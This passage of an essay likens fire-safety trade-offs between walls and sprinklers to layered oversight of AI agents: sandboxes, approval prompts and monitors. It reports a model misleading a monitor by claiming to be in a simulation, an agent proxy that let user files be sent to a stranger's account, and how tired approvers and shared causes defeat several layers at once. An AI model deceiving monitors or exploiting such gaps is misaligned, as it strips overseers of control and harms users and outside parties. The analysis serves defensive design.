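Licht argues against relaxing the walls in *Clarifying The Issue of Fire Protection Balance*. Licht was technical director of an alliance that promotes fire-resistant construction, and acknowledges financial interests on both sides. The paper estimates that the new American codes of the early 2000s would cut the cost of commercial construction by 2% to 5%, partly by reducing many four-hour fire walls to two or three hours. It quotes a state fire marshal who supported sprinklers but said that "you can't have just one line of protection".

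Some of Licht's evidence is weak. The paper lists 55 American fires in 2000 that each caused over $5 million of damage. Seventeen buildings had sprinklers, which controlled the fire in only two. But a fire that sprinklers control quickly will seldom do $5 million of damage, so the list leaves out most of their successes. Licht also credits stricter building codes in places like California for the low fire death rate in the western states, 7 per million people compared with nearly 18 in the South. But in the same table, the West has the highest property loss per person, so codes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

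Arson is a better argument. Licht estimates that about 15% of commercial building fires are arson, and points out that an arsonist can usually disable the sprinklers before starting the fire. Removing a concrete wall is much harder. An AI agent may likewise interfere with whichever layer it can reach.

Later evidence has not settled the dispute. AMCA's *Impact of Fire-Sprinkler Trade-offs* (2018) summarises research for a foundation of state fire marshals. It reports that building safety scores fell after the new codes took effect in 2000 and provisionally attributes this to overreliance on sprinklers, but says more data are needed. AMCA is a trade association whose members make fire dampers, a passive measure. Lower scores do not establish that more people died or that fires did more damage.

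In its 1992 request to NIST, Congress also asked when reducing or removing one kind of protection would create an unacceptable risk. More than a decade later, the International Code Council, which writes the International Building Code, was still looking for a way to compare different kinds of protection. Its *Area of Study* (2005) lists as an objective a statement of the code's safety levels that would let people compare dissimilar systems.

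American codes often allowed a hospital with sprinklers to replace a corridor wall rated to resist fire for one hour with one that only had to resist smoke. In Koffel's figures, just 40 of an estimated 1,430 fires in hospitals and hospices from 2006 to 2010 spread beyond the room where they began. But the data don't record whether the walls had a fire rating or whether the fire reached the corridor, so we can't tell whether the weaker walls made a difference.

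### Fewer approvals inside a sandbox

AI developers make a similar exchange when they stop asking users to approve each step an agent takes in a sandbox. Anthropic says that a tight perimeter makes it possible to relax oversight, and it publishes a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended.

Removing approval requests adds little risk if they were stopping few harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the share who refused a dangerous command fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Suppose a sandbox stops 99% of harmful actions aimed at something outside it, and a tired user would refuse 5% of the rest. Approval then lowers the share that succeeds from 1% to 0.95%. Halving the sandbox's failure rate would lower it to 0.5%, ten times the improvement, without interrupting anyone.

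An approval system can weaken the sandbox. In Claude Code, a tired user can approve a command to run outside the sandbox, so the two layers are far from independent. Removing the option to approve such exceptions, as in the first version of Cowork, removes a weak layer and strengthens the sandbox.

Watching an agent for trouble may be a better use of people's attention than approving every step. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. But Anthropic warns that drift becomes harder to notice as commands get more complicated and users run several agents at once.

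The reason to keep some approval is that a reviewer can catch harmful actions that a sandbox allows. Cowork's proxy allowed a user's files to be sent to a stranger's account because the destination was on its allowlist. A person who understood the command might have noticed the unfamiliar account key, but most Cowork users could not have, so an attentive expert or a classifier would have been a more realistic second layer than a permission request.

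A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so if the agent can edit them without the user's approval, no layer protects them. Koffel describes the same mistake in proposals for low-rise apartment buildings. The sprinkler standard for these buildings does not require sprinklers in the attic, yet some people proposed removing the attic's internal barriers because the building had sprinklers. That would have left the attic with neither sprinklers nor internal barriers to control a fire.

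### Conditions for a sound trade

Relaxing one layer because of another makes sense only if the other layer covers the same harm. The attic proposals fail this test. So does the argument that an agent needs no approval to edit files in a shared folder if it cannot reach the internet.

**Independence.** Suppose the owner of the building with the 20% and 10% failure rates wants a cheaper wall that fails in 40% of fires, and will accept at most a 5% chance that both layers fail. Assuming the layers fail independently, the owner calculates a 4% chance (0.4 × 0.1) and builds the cheaper wall. If a shared cause defeats both layers in 5% of fires, both actually fail in 6.8% of fires, which is over the limit.

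In that case, the better wall would also have exceeded the limit, at 5.8%. The cheaper wall adds only one percentage point, compared with two if the layers were independent. So if weaker walls have done little extra harm, the reason may be that walls and sprinklers fail together, not that sprinklers are good enough by themselves. It is sensible to look for a shared cause before deciding which layer to relax.

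For agents, likely shared causes of failure include an administrator account that controls both the sandbox and the monitor, a server that both depend on, and information that comes from the agent. For example, Claude Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation misled a monitor. Relaxing a network limit because such a monitor is in place would be unwise, since the model could attack in the mistaken belief that it is in a simulation, and the monitor could allow the attack for the same reason.

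The result also depends on how well the remaining layer works in practice. The NFPA's estimate of how often American sprinklers fail to operate fell from 16% to 7% when better records became available. If the wall fails in 40% of fires and the two layers fail independently, the chance that both fail is 6.4% using the first estimate and 2.8% using the second. The first result is above the owner's 5% limit and the second is below it, so the decision depends on which estimate is right. When the evidence is uncertain, it is safer to use the highest failure rate that the tests have not ruled out.

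Anthropic and Irregular made this kind of trade when they relied on the network being closed instead of using the usual classifiers. A simple test, trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment, would have shown that the network was open.

Operators have to test more often after removing a layer, because a second layer also reveals faults in the first. If a monitor detects an agent contacting a machine outside its sandbox, the operator learns that the sandbox has a hole. Without the monitor, the hole may go unnoticed until an agent causes harm through it.

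**A tolerable outcome if the remaining layer fails.** Relaxing one layer in exchange for adding another can reduce the average loss while making the worst case much worse. Suppose a large fire destroys an entire one-storey building without sprinklers. With sprinklers, the building code may allow one four times as large. If sprinklers are effective in 89% of large fires, and damage is negligible when they are, the average loss is 0.44 times that of the smaller building (0.11 × 4). But when the sprinklers fail, the fire destroys four times as much. An owner with many insured warehouses might accept this, but a hospital has less reason to, since many of its patients cannot leave by themselves.

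Companies may similarly respond to a good sandbox by giving agents more access or letting them run longer. Fewer tasks may then go wrong, but one failure can do more damage. In the cyber tests, failures also harmed outside organisations that had never agreed to the risk.

For the coding agent with the broken checkout page, a company could drop approval for edits and test runs if the agent works on a copy of the code, with a test database and no credentials for live systems. If something goes wrong, the company can delete the copy and start again. The company should still review the finished change before merging it into the live shop. If the container holds an unrestricted access token like the one at PocketOS, the company should remove it before dropping the approvals.
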